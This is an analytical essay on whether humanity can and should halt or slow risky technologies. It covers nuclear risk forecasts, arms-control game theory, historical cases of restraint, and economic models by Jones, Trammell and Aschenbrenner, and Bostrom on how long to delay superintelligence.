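No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so estimates of the risk rest on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked for estimates from specialists and from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The first row of the table comes from a study it published in 2024 and the others from a tournament it held in 2022. All figures are medians.

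| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 1% | 5% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 8% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction by 2100 | 0.07% | 0.55% |

Dividing the last row by the one above it suggests that, if a nuclear war killed a tenth of humanity, the chance of extinction would be about 2% according to the superforecasters and 7% according to the specialists. The superforecasters' overall estimate for extinction is close to Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the next hundred years, though his also covers permanent collapse.

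The answers don't fit together very well. If the superforecasters' 1% by 2045 continued at the same yearly rate, the chance of a nuclear war that killed more than 10 million people by 2100 would be just under 4%. That is no higher than the estimate for a war that killed a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, though it should also cover much smaller wars. The two groups of superforecasters were not the same, but the mismatch suggests that the answers are rough guesses.

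Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or two, and nobody knows whether their skill extends to 2100. Specialists may have chosen to study nuclear war because they already thought it was likely. We also can't tell from the record since 1945 whether the superforecasters or the specialists are right, because it is too short.

The effects of a nuclear war are also disputed. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that smoke from a full-scale war between the United States and Russia would block so much sunlight that more than 5 billion people could starve. The estimate depends on how much soot the fires would send into the upper atmosphere. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would reach that height than earlier studies had assumed. Even if 5 billion people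 died, about 3 billion would still be alive, though many of them might die later if trade and government collapsed.

Combining these estimates shows how much the dispute about the long peace matters. Suppose a war as deadly as the Second World War starts once every 161 years, half of such wars turn nuclear, and 2% of nuclear wars end in extinction. The risk of extinction is then about 0.6% a century. If the changes since 1950 have made such wars four times rarer, the risk is about 0.16%. Using the specialists' 7% instead of 2% would multiply either figure by 3.5, so uncertainty about what a nuclear war would do matters about as much as uncertainty about whether one will happen.

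If the risk of extinction were 0.6% a century, a world that kept its present nuclear weapons and faced no other danger would last about 16,000 years on average. It would still be at terrible risk of losing billions of people. But on these figures, nuclear war alone doesn't make staying as we are an urgent threat to the species. Anyone who argues that human violence is likely to end humanity within a few centuries probably has to point to other weapons, such as engineered pathogens.

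## Competition between groups and the difficulty of standing still

In April 1972, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. Within about two years, its leaders had set up a new agency to develop more of them. Governments that would all prefer to live without a weapon may still build it, because each has to guess what the others are doing. Every way of staying as we are has this difficulty, because a country that halts a technology, or refuses to alter its own people, takes a risk if its rivals don't do the same.

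### The security dilemma

Pinker's two fearful neighbours could rely on a state to punish attackers, but countries have no government above them. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains why this makes restraint difficult even for countries satisfied with what they have. Many things a country does to make itself safer make other countries less safe, which is called the *security dilemma*. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but the large navy Britain needed to protect its shipping could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade.

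Suppose two countries, A and B, can each build a new weapon or hold back. The table gives the value of each outcome, first to A and then to B. Higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries like mutual restraint best, so neither can gain by cheating. Jervis takes this ranking from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters who cooperate all eat well, but if one chases a rabbit, the others get nothing.

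Restraint is stable if each country is confident enough that the other will hold back. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 4*q* to A on average, and building is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Holding back is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. Two countries that are each 60% sure that the other will hold back will therefore both build, and each will get 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both held back. Restraint is harder to sustain with more rivals. If ten countries each independently have a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten hold back is only about 60%.

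How confident a country needs to be that others will hold back depends heavily on how much it would suffer by holding back alone. If holding back alone were worth 1.5 to A instead of 0, A would need to be only one-third sure that B would hold back too. At −4, it would need to be 86% sure. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island, could wait until an enemy had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics.

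Fear can also stop people from noticing that restraint is possible. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo recommended building a line. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

### What verification changes

Sometimes the temptation to cheat is stronger. If building alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each country would do better by building, whatever the other did. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. If the countries play only once, restraint isn't worthwhile for either of them, even if they trust each other.

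Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argues that cooperation also depends on whether countries can tell when others are cheating. To see why, suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, early enough for the other country to catch up, so that both end up with 2. Building alone is then worth 5 − 3d on average, and holding back alone is worth 2d. Restraint is the better choice if

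q > 2(1 − d) / (1 + d).

| Chance of catching a cheat | How sure each country must be of the other |
|---|---|
| 0% | no level of confidence is enough |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 29% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 99% | 1% |

Good inspection can therefore replace most of the trust. In a passage that Verdoux quotes, Walker objects that relinquishment leads to "the usual disarmament impasse". In this example, countries can escape the impasse if they have a good chance of catching each other cheating.

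Countries have to catch cheating early. If the first country to build a weapon gains a permanent advantage, catching it a month later doesn't help its rivals. Jervis notes that a country that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States was strong enough to wait, while supporters thought catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

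Inspectors can't check future intentions either. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a country that is content today may not be in ten years. This is a particular problem for a halt meant to be permanent.

### What competition selects for

Over longer periods, competition can change what people are as well as what they build. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that evolution favours whatever spreads best, which may not include the things people value. In one of his scenarios, people copy their minds into computers, and these uploads can duplicate themselves quickly. Uploads that do nothing but work and make copies come to outnumber those that also spend time on art, friendship and jokes. In another scenario, uploads replace parts of their own minds with more efficient standard modules. Eventually the economy is full of complex and intelligent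 activity, but nobody is conscious.

Even a small advantage in growth would be enough for one group to become most of the population. Suppose that 1% of a population gives up everything that doesn't help it grow, and as a result grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else. It will make up half the population after about 460 years and 99% after about 920. If the advantage is ten percentage points, which seems possible for minds that can copy themselves, the same changes take about 46 and 92 years.

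If Bostrom is right, staying as we are would protect what people value only if everyone did so. Otherwise, those who refused to change would become a small minority with little influence. Letting everyone transform themselves as they liked would also fail to protect it, because the fastest-growing groups would still take over.

Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. It could tax whatever spreads too well and subsidise what people value. In the example above, a tax that slowed the faster group by one percentage point would be enough. Bostrom says a singleton might be a democratic world government, or even a moral code that everyone shared and enforced. But it would have to cover the whole world, which brings a danger of tyranny, and people would have to create it before the faster group became too powerful to tax.

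### Hanson's defence of competition

Robin Hanson expects much the same competition but is less troubled by it. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of uploaded minds that copy themselves until wages fall to about the cost of running a mind. Hanson thinks most of these minds would still find life worth living, as most of our ancestors probably did when they were very poor. He points out that foragers would have disliked the way farmers lived, and farmers would dislike much about us. Our dislike of how our descendants live is therefore weak evidence that something has gone wrong.

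Hanson has since argued that too little competition is dangerous. War, famine and disease used to destroy small societies whose customs stopped working. Today a few large, rich cultures face much less of this pressure, so their customs can drift in a harmful direction for a long time before anything corrects them. His main example is falling fertility.

Competition removes some bad customs, but conquest is a terrible way to do it, and conquerors have destroyed many societies whose only fault was having weaker weapons. Hanson's reassurance also depends on the uploads being enough like us to enjoy their lives. That is plausible if they are faithful copies of human brains, but the reassurance doesn't apply to Bostrom's scenario, in which competition has removed consciousness.

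### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people to work on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

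Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no sign of a weapons programme. If his superiors also believed it, they may have been in a situation like the stag hunt, and inspections might have reassured them. But they may have wanted the weapons regardless of what the Americans were doing.

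Governments spent much of the 1990s discussing a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets. The first objection has some merit, because a factory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

The treaty still seems to have done some good. Most countries never started a programme, and no government has openly used biological weapons in war since 1945. But most governments had little to gain from them. When President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, the United States already had nuclear weapons, and many of its officers thought germs were too unreliable to use in battle.

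### Nuclear tests

Test bans have worked better, partly because nuclear explosions are hard to hide. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began an informal moratorium in 1958. It collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and exploded the largest bomb ever built.

In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a long way off. Underground tests were harder to detect because they could be mistaken for earthquakes. The United States wanted up to seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union offered no more than three, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. Radioactive fallout decreased, but governments carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China never signed, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974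 and 1980 respectively.

Detection had improved greatly by 1996, when a treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature. The treaty has never come into force, because several countries whose approval it needs, including the United States, have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Yet from 1999 to 2025, only North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons. The older nuclear powers gave up little by stopping, since they kept their weapons, had data from about 2,000 earlier explosions and could use computer simulations instead of new tests.

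### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is often said to have given up guns altogether. Portuguese traders brought them in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, took control of gunmaking and let it decline. Japan then went back to the sword for more than two centuries. Perrin thought this was partly because samurai disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a skilled warrior.

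Later historians dispute much of this story. David Howell has shown that guns remained common in Japanese villages, where farmers used them to hunt and to scare animals away from crops. Samurai also continued to study gunnery. It is more accurate to say that Japan kept its guns but stopped improving them.

Japan also had little need for better guns. The Tokugawa had defeated their last major rivals by 1615, and no foreign power seriously threatened the islands for most of the next two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese lords were soon buying modern rifles. Even in Perrin's version, then, the case shows that a country without serious rivals can neglect a weapon for a long time, which is less helpful to a government whose rivals are still improving theirs.

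### Edited embryos

Germline editing, which changes genes that a child can pass on, is a more recent test of restraint. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and that none of the 96 explicitly permitted it.

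This counts against Verdoux's expectation that a ban would simply drive such experiments underground. One scientist did work in secret, but there was no rush to follow him, even though no worldwide treaty forbids such editing. (A European treaty, the Oviedo Convention, does forbid it, but only in the countries that have ratified it.)

However, few people have had to give up much so far. Editing could still injure the child, and most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can avoid passing it on by screening their embryos instead. Holding back will be harder if editing becomes safe and can give children advantages that screening can't. In 2025, investors put about $30 million into Preventive, a start-up researching embryo editing.

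### Where restraint has worked

In the successful cases, those who held back gave up little. The nuclear powers could manage without more tests, Tokugawa Japan had no enemy to fight, and most parents had an alternative to gene editing. South Africa, the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up, dismantled its six around 1990, when the Cold War and the fighting near its borders were ending. The Soviet Union, by contrast, expected a large advantage from its biological weapons programme and had little chance of being caught cheating.

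This makes it hard to relinquish a technology that offers large military or commercial gains. But governments can sometimes make it easier. Better seismometers made a wider nuclear test ban practical, and substitutes made CFCs cheap to give up. People who want a lasting halt may therefore achieve more by paying for detectors and substitutes than by asking rivals to trust each other.

### Competition without growth

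A halt that worked would also change competition within countries. If output grows by 2% a year, a group can become 10% richer in about five years without anybody else losing. Once growth stops, a group can become richer only at someone else's expense.

In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argues that rising living standards make people more tolerant, fairer to the poor and more committed to democracy. People judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with other people. When most people are better off than they used to be, they worry less about others overtaking them. Friedman therefore thinks even a rich country is in danger if it stops growing.

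His evidence comes mainly from the histories of the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and he accepts there are exceptions. The Great Depression helped bring Hitler to power in Germany, but in the United States it led to the New Deal. A country's institutions seem to matter at least as much as its growth rate.

Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva studied zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group's gains come at the expense of others. They surveyed about 20,000 Americans and found that people whose families had become better off over the generations were less likely to think this way. International data also suggested that people who grow up during periods of faster growth have less zero-sum views. These findings support part of Friedman's explanation.

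Zero-sum thinkers wanted tighter limits on immigration but also favoured more redistribution and affirmative action, so they were not simply less tolerant. The survey measured political opinions, which can't establish whether slower growth would make anyone violent.

### Income and civil war

Poor countries have more civil wars than rich ones, but wars also make countries poor. To find out whether falling incomes cause conflict, Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti (2004) used changes in rainfall, which affect harvests but can't be influenced by rebels. They studied 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. A five-percentage-point drop in economic growth increased the likelihood of civil conflict in the following year by about half.

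Antonio Ciccone objected in 2011 that year-to-year changes in rainfall are misleading. Rainfall usually returns to normal after a very wet year, so an ordinary year can look like a dry one. When Ciccone used the amount of rain instead and added more recent data, he found no reliable link between low rainfall and conflict. Miguel and Satyanath replied that their result still held for the original period, and that the later data were a weak test because rainfall had become a poor predictor of economic growth in Africa after 2000.

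Growth can also cause violence. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found that falling coffee prices increased fighting in Colombia's coffee-growing areas, probably because lower wages made joining an armed group more attractive. Rising oil prices increased fighting in oil-producing areas, where there was more to steal.

All of these studies cover sudden changes in fairly poor countries. They give some reason to fear a halt that caused a sudden collapse in income, but they provide little evidence about a rich society that slowly stopped growing.

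### Peaceful societies with little growth

Some rich countries have come close to that. Italy's output per person was about the same in 2019 as in 2000, but its homicide rate fell by more than half. Japan has grown slowly since the early 1990s and still has one of the lowest homicide rates in the world. Many Italians did turn to populist parties, as Friedman might have predicted. But both countries traded with a growing world and used its inventions, which they couldn't have done if every country had stopped.

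Tokugawa Japan is closer to a real halt because it had little foreign trade. Its population stayed at around 30 million from the early eighteenth century to the mid-nineteenth, and income per person grew very slowly. Japan had famines and peasant revolts in this period, but no major wars. The shoguns kept the peace partly by requiring lords to leave their families in the capital as hostages. They also persecuted Christians and forbade people to leave the country. Japan is good evidence that a stagnant society can avoid war for a long time, but it did so without the tolerance and democracy that Friedman hopes growth will support.

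Economic growth isn't necessary for a fall in violence, since most of the decline in English homicide came before the rapid growth of the nineteenth century. Nor is it enough to keep countries at peace. Europe's economies had been growing for decades when the First World War began, and Germany's rapid growth was one of the things that alarmed its neighbours.

### Pacing AI in 2026

Attempts to slow AI development are a hard test of restraint because the companies and countries involved expect an enormous advantage from being ahead. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that 1,386 people had signed by September. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, since competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. Amodei (2026), in *We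 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, and Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and prefers a pause followed by negotiations with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks that development has to stop. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to the proposed restrictions instead. He calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to control, according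 to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that senior Chinese advisers also rejected a slowdown in December. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, which could help American companies trust each other, but neither government would learn what the other country's laboratories were doing unless both agreed to let inspectors in.

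## How much risk from a new technology is worth accepting

Slower progress prolongs state risk, but it may reduce transition risk by giving people more time to be careful.

### When speed itself is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner based their argument against halting on state risk. Later in the same paper they study transition risk, by making the hazard depend on how fast technology advances as well as on how advanced it is:

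hazard = d·A^α·v^ζ·x^β.

Here *v* is the speed of progress, and the exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly speed increases the danger. As before, *A* is the level of technology, and a lower *x* means more precautions.

Suppose progress becomes twice as fast while precautions stay the same. Society then spends half as long at each stage of development, but the yearly hazard is 2^ζ times as high, so the total risk of each stage is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 0.5, the total falls by about 30%. If ζ is 1, it stays the same, and if ζ is 2, it doubles.

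We can think of each new technology as an experiment, and of ζ as describing how the risk of experiments changes when they are run together. When ζ is 1, an experiment is equally risky alone or alongside others, so hurrying only makes the danger come sooner. When ζ is below 1, experiments are safer when run together, perhaps because one monitoring system can watch them all. When ζ is above 1, they are more dangerous together, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one accident before the next experiment starts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't estimate ζ, and it probably differs between technologies.

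If a planner responds to faster progress with stricter rules, a brief acceleration can lower total risk even at a higher ζ. Once the planner has begun to take precautions, the acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, as in the economists' main example, this threshold rises from 1 to 5. The economists warn that the model exaggerates this effect because it assumes that a single sacrifice protects against every experiment under way. That is realistic for testing wastewater for new diseases, but not for safety equipment, which each laboratory needs to have for itself.

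If transition risk were the only risk, a complete halt would be safest whatever the value of ζ, because society would never reach the more dangerous technologies. With even a small state risk, a complete halt is no longer safest. In the table, ζ is 2, and at today's speed society takes 50 years to cross a dangerous stage of development.

| Speed of progress | Years in the stage | State risk per year | Transition risk per year | Cumulative risk |
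|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 25 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.43 |
| Today's | 50 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.25 |
| Half of today's | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.20 |
| A tenth of today's | 500 | 0.1% | 0.004% | 0.52 |
| Halted | no limit | 0.1% | 0 | no limit |

The safest speed here is half of today's. As progress slows towards zero, the time spent in the stage grows without limit, and so does the total state risk. The safest speed is therefore above zero whenever there is any state risk, but it can be very low. If the state risk were 0.001% a year instead of 0.1%, the safest speed would be a twentieth of today's.

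In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to the safest speed. Beyond that speed, people have to decide how much risk the benefits are worth.

### Russian roulette for growth

Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, studies that decision with what he calls a "Russian roulette" model. Each generation chooses whether to do research. Research usually raises its consumption by a proportion *g*, but with a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills everyone in that generation. A generation that does no research keeps what it has and faces no danger. Research is worthwhile if, approximately,

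g > π/(1 − π) × value of life,

where the value of life is how many years of consumption a year of life is worth. Jones later put this at about six for the United States, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. If research raises consumption by 2%, a generation with that value of life should accept a chance of disaster up to about 0.33%. If the value of life rose to 20, the limit would fall to 0.1%.

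When γ is 1 or more, the value of life rises faster than consumption, so a rich enough society stops doing research, however small the fixed risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the same preference for safety to protect a growing world. In Jones's model, that preference ends growth because he assumes that stopping is perfectly safe.

Jones also considers the model too simple, because research produces vaccines and safer roads as well as new dangers. In a fuller version, society moves scientists towards life-saving work. Consumption keeps growing, though perhaps by 1% a year instead of 4%.

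### What wealth and longer life are worth

Jones (2023) applies the same reasoning to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Suppose advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of human extinction. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as the value of life is below 10, the growth rate divided by the risk.

If γ is 1, the value of life rises slowly and reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. People would use the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, the value of life reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%, so they would stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead, the limit would be 5, which the value of life already exceeds, so nobody should start. Jones says that he made up the 1% and 2%, so the results only show how much the decision depends on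 numbers that nobody knows.

In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people first adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting for three possible benefits. Without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year.

| γ | Consumption grows 10% a year | Consumption becomes infinite | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
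| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 and the value of life is six, even infinite consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now. Someone who would otherwise get no richer should accept a risk of up to one in seven for it. But ordinary growth will eventually provide much of the same benefit without the risk, which halves the limit to one in fourteen, or about 7%.

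Longer life is worth a much larger risk because its value doesn't shrink in this way. Jones describes deaths avoided and deaths from extinction as in the same units. A person who would otherwise live another 100 years might reasonably accept some danger to live another 200. Much of the case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends on whether it would help people live longer.

Jones mentions two reasons for more caution. His models treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, whereas many people think extinction is worse. The models also leave out safety research, and the chance to do such research might make it better to wait.

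### Waiting for a safer moment

Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of how long to wait. Suppose that the background hazard is *h* = 0.1% a year, and that a new technology would end it for good. Introducing the technology now would carry a 10% risk of extinction, but safety research reduces that risk by *s* = 5% of its current value each year. If people introduce the technology after *t* years, humanity's chance of survival is

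S = e^(−ht) × (1 − p), with p = 10% × e^(−st).

Waiting a little longer lowers the transition risk by *s* × *p* a year. The cost is *h* × (1 − *p*), because a catastrophe during the wait makes a difference only if the transition would have succeeded. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

p > h/(s + h).

With these numbers, the right side is 0.1/5.1, or about 2%. The transition risk takes about 33 years to fall from 10% to that level.

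| Delay | Transition risk when the delay ends | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90.0% |
| 10 years | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| 33 years | 2.0% | 94.9% |
| 50 years | 0.8% | 94.3% |
| 100 years | 0.07% | 90.4% |
| 200 years | practically 0% | 81.9% |

Any delay between 20 and 50 years gives a chance above 94%, so the exact date doesn't matter much. A delay of a century is only slightly better than none, and a permanent delay is fatal.

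People should wait longer if the world is safer than this. If the background hazard is 0.32% a century, as Ord's estimates suggested for a frozen world, they should wait about 100 years, until the transition risk is below 0.1%. They should also wait longer if the technology would do less good. If it only halved the background hazard, waiting 46 years, until the transition risk was about 1%, would maximize humanity's expected lifetime.

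All of this assumes that safety research keeps succeeding at a known rate. Gan shows how much can depend on that rate. In his scenario, a company must keep its monthly risk of catastrophe below a fixed ceiling. Without new safety knowledge, the final AI system would be 57 times too dangerous, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times. This would take about 17 months if the company used all its computing power for safety, and it has 30 months, including a year of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the company can't meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline.

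Competition also matters. A government that thought it had a 1% chance of being destroyed each year might use that figure for *h* and accept a transition risk of up to 17%. In the example, it would act at once. Safety research could even make such a government more dangerous. If a discovery cut the transition risk from 20% to 15%, the government would stop waiting, although humanity would be much safer if the government waited until the risk fell to 2%.

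### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom applies similar mathematics to superintelligence, but he asks what would be best for people alive today. Every option carries some risk for them, as it does for his heart patient.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If it goes well, he assumes that new medicine would keep everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it increases life expectancy when

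(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below about 97%.

That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Even with only a 10% chance that a safe superintelligence would give people 1,400 years, and no change in lifespans otherwise, the limit would be 77%. With a 1% chance, it would be 25%.

People may be able to wait for a lower risk, so Bostrom doesn't conclude that they should accept one of 97%. An average remaining life of 40 years corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. Using that rate in place of *h* in the previous example gives a limit of 2.5/(5 + 2.5), or about 33%. The 10% risk is already below that limit, so people now alive would do best to act at once. If the risk started at 50%, they would do best to wait about eight years.

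The next table compares the two standpoints for different rates of safety progress, starting from a transition risk of 10%.

| Fall in transition risk per year | Best delay for humanity's survival (h = 0.1%) | Best delay for people now alive (h = 2.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 years | none |
| 2% | 37 years | none |
| 5% | 33 years | none |
| 20% | 15 years | none |
| 50% | 8 years | 1.5 years |

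The best delay for humanity is longest when safety progress is fairly slow. Waiting achieves little if progress is very slow, and a short delay is enough if it is fast. Bostrom finds the same pattern for people now alive, for whom the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. If the risk is extreme and nothing reduces it, the best choice even in his model is never to build superintelligence.

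The 2.5% probably overstates the harm of a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.76% of the world's population dies each year. Most people now alive are young enough to survive a short wait, whereas a constant death rate assumes that a child and a 90-year-old are equally likely to die. With 0.76% in place of 2.5%, the limit in the main example falls from 33% to 13%. Acting at once is still better for people now alive, but only slightly. If safety research reduced the risk by 10% a year, they would do better to wait about three years.

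### Going quickly, then pausing

Bostrom's later models make the timing more realistic. He expects safety research to be most productive after developers have just built a system that could become superintelligent but before they put it to use. Researchers could then test the real system and use its abilities in their own work. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

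A pause at that point would reduce the risk much more than an equally long pause earlier. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan for people now alive is to develop the system quickly ("swift to harbor") and then wait some months or a few years ("slow to berth").

In the model, people who care less about the distant future should wait longer, because the extra centuries count for less. People should wait less time if life after superintelligence would also be much better. Safety tests help because people can go ahead when a system keeps passing and wait when it fails, as long as those in charge act on the results.

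The best date also differs between people, since a healthy 20-year-old can wait longer than someone who is dying. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier date, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time. Better medicine would favour a later one. He calculates that if ordinary research cut deaths from ageing by 90%, people could wait 50 years with about the same risk of dying as they now face in less than ten.

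A government can't simply choose the date in Bostrom's model. He warns that a badly designed pause could move research to the military or to less careful countries, or become permanent. It could also let computing power build up, making progress dangerously fast once the pause ended. He prefers that a leading developer use part of its lead to work on safety, because that kind of pause ends when a rival catches up. He thinks the leader is only a few months ahead, so the pause would be short.

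### Living people or all generations

In the main example, a 33-year delay raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 95%. But if 170,000 people keep dying each day, about 2 billion will die during the wait, or roughly a quarter of the number now alive. The delay would therefore be bad for most people now alive, because an average person's chance of living to see the new technology succeed would fall from 90% to about 72%.

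Delay would deprive about 1.5 billion living people of the chance to benefit, but it would raise the chance of existing by five percentage points for everyone born later. If future people count as much as living people, these two effects are equal when about 31 billion people are yet to be born, which would take around 240 years at about 130 million births a year. On that assumption, anyone who thinks humanity might last for thousands of years should prefer to wait.

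Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if they made extinction less likely. The 2026 paper reaches a different result because it leaves those generations out.

However, caring about future people doesn't always make a large risk unacceptable. Jones imagines a world in which the same number of people are born each year and AI would double how long each of them lives. Someone who counted every future generation equally should accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for this, because every generation would benefit. But this assumes that people must adopt the technology now or never. If they can make it safer first, waiting a few decades would lose almost none of the benefit over a long future, so accepting a 50% risk now would be reckless.

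Some philosophers hold that we have no duty to bring happy people into existence, however many there might be. On this view, extinction is bad because it harms the people who die, and nobody is wronged by never being born. People can sincerely hold this view about whom morality protects and still make great sacrifices for others. But many who accept it also want humanity to continue, and Bostrom's calculation leaves out that wish.

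### Objections to Bostrom's standpoint

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of making a reckless policy look reasonable. Häggström calls one passage a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Policymakers may remember the surgery and the 170,000 daily deaths but forget that the calculation ignores future generations.

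Bostrom says in the paper that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, and he told critics online that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a better and more complicated view, and he prefers to study such parts separately. In several earlier papers he studied the opposite standpoint, which counts all possible future people, on its own. This is a fair defence of the method. But he concludes the paper by calling surgery "the appropriate analogy" without qualification, so Häggström has reason to worry about how people will use the paper.

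Häggström also doubts that living people want what the model assumes. He thinks most ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom allows for some caution by making each extra year of life worth less than the one before, but the decline is gradual enough that someone with 40 years left would still accept a coin flip between dying now and living another 102 years. Many people would surely refuse, and a model based on their preferences would imply a longer wait.

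People also care about what happens to others. Bostrom argues that this makes little difference to the best date, because old people who want to wait for their grandchildren's sake balance young people who want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. That may be right for relatives who are alive now, but it doesn't cover people who care about descendants not yet born, or about the survival of their language, religion or country.

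Another objection compares two cases in which each person faces the same risk of death. In the first, superintelligence has a 30% chance of killing everyone. In the second, it is certain to kill 30% of people, chosen at random, and everyone else gets a very long life. Bostrom's model treats these as equally good. Most people would be horrified by the second, yet it is arguably better because humanity would survive. Bostrom replies that his simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, not whether a risk is acceptable. He adds that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing technological progress to continue, even if the outcomes are equally good.

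Critics also say that superintelligence isn't the only way to live longer. Governments could spend far more on research into ageing, which might save many of the same people without endangering everyone. Bostrom agrees that success in this research would justify a longer wait, but thinks progress has been slow. Critics add that the model leaves out fates worse than death, such as a small group using superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever. If such outcomes are at all likely, people now alive have more to lose than their remaining 40 years.

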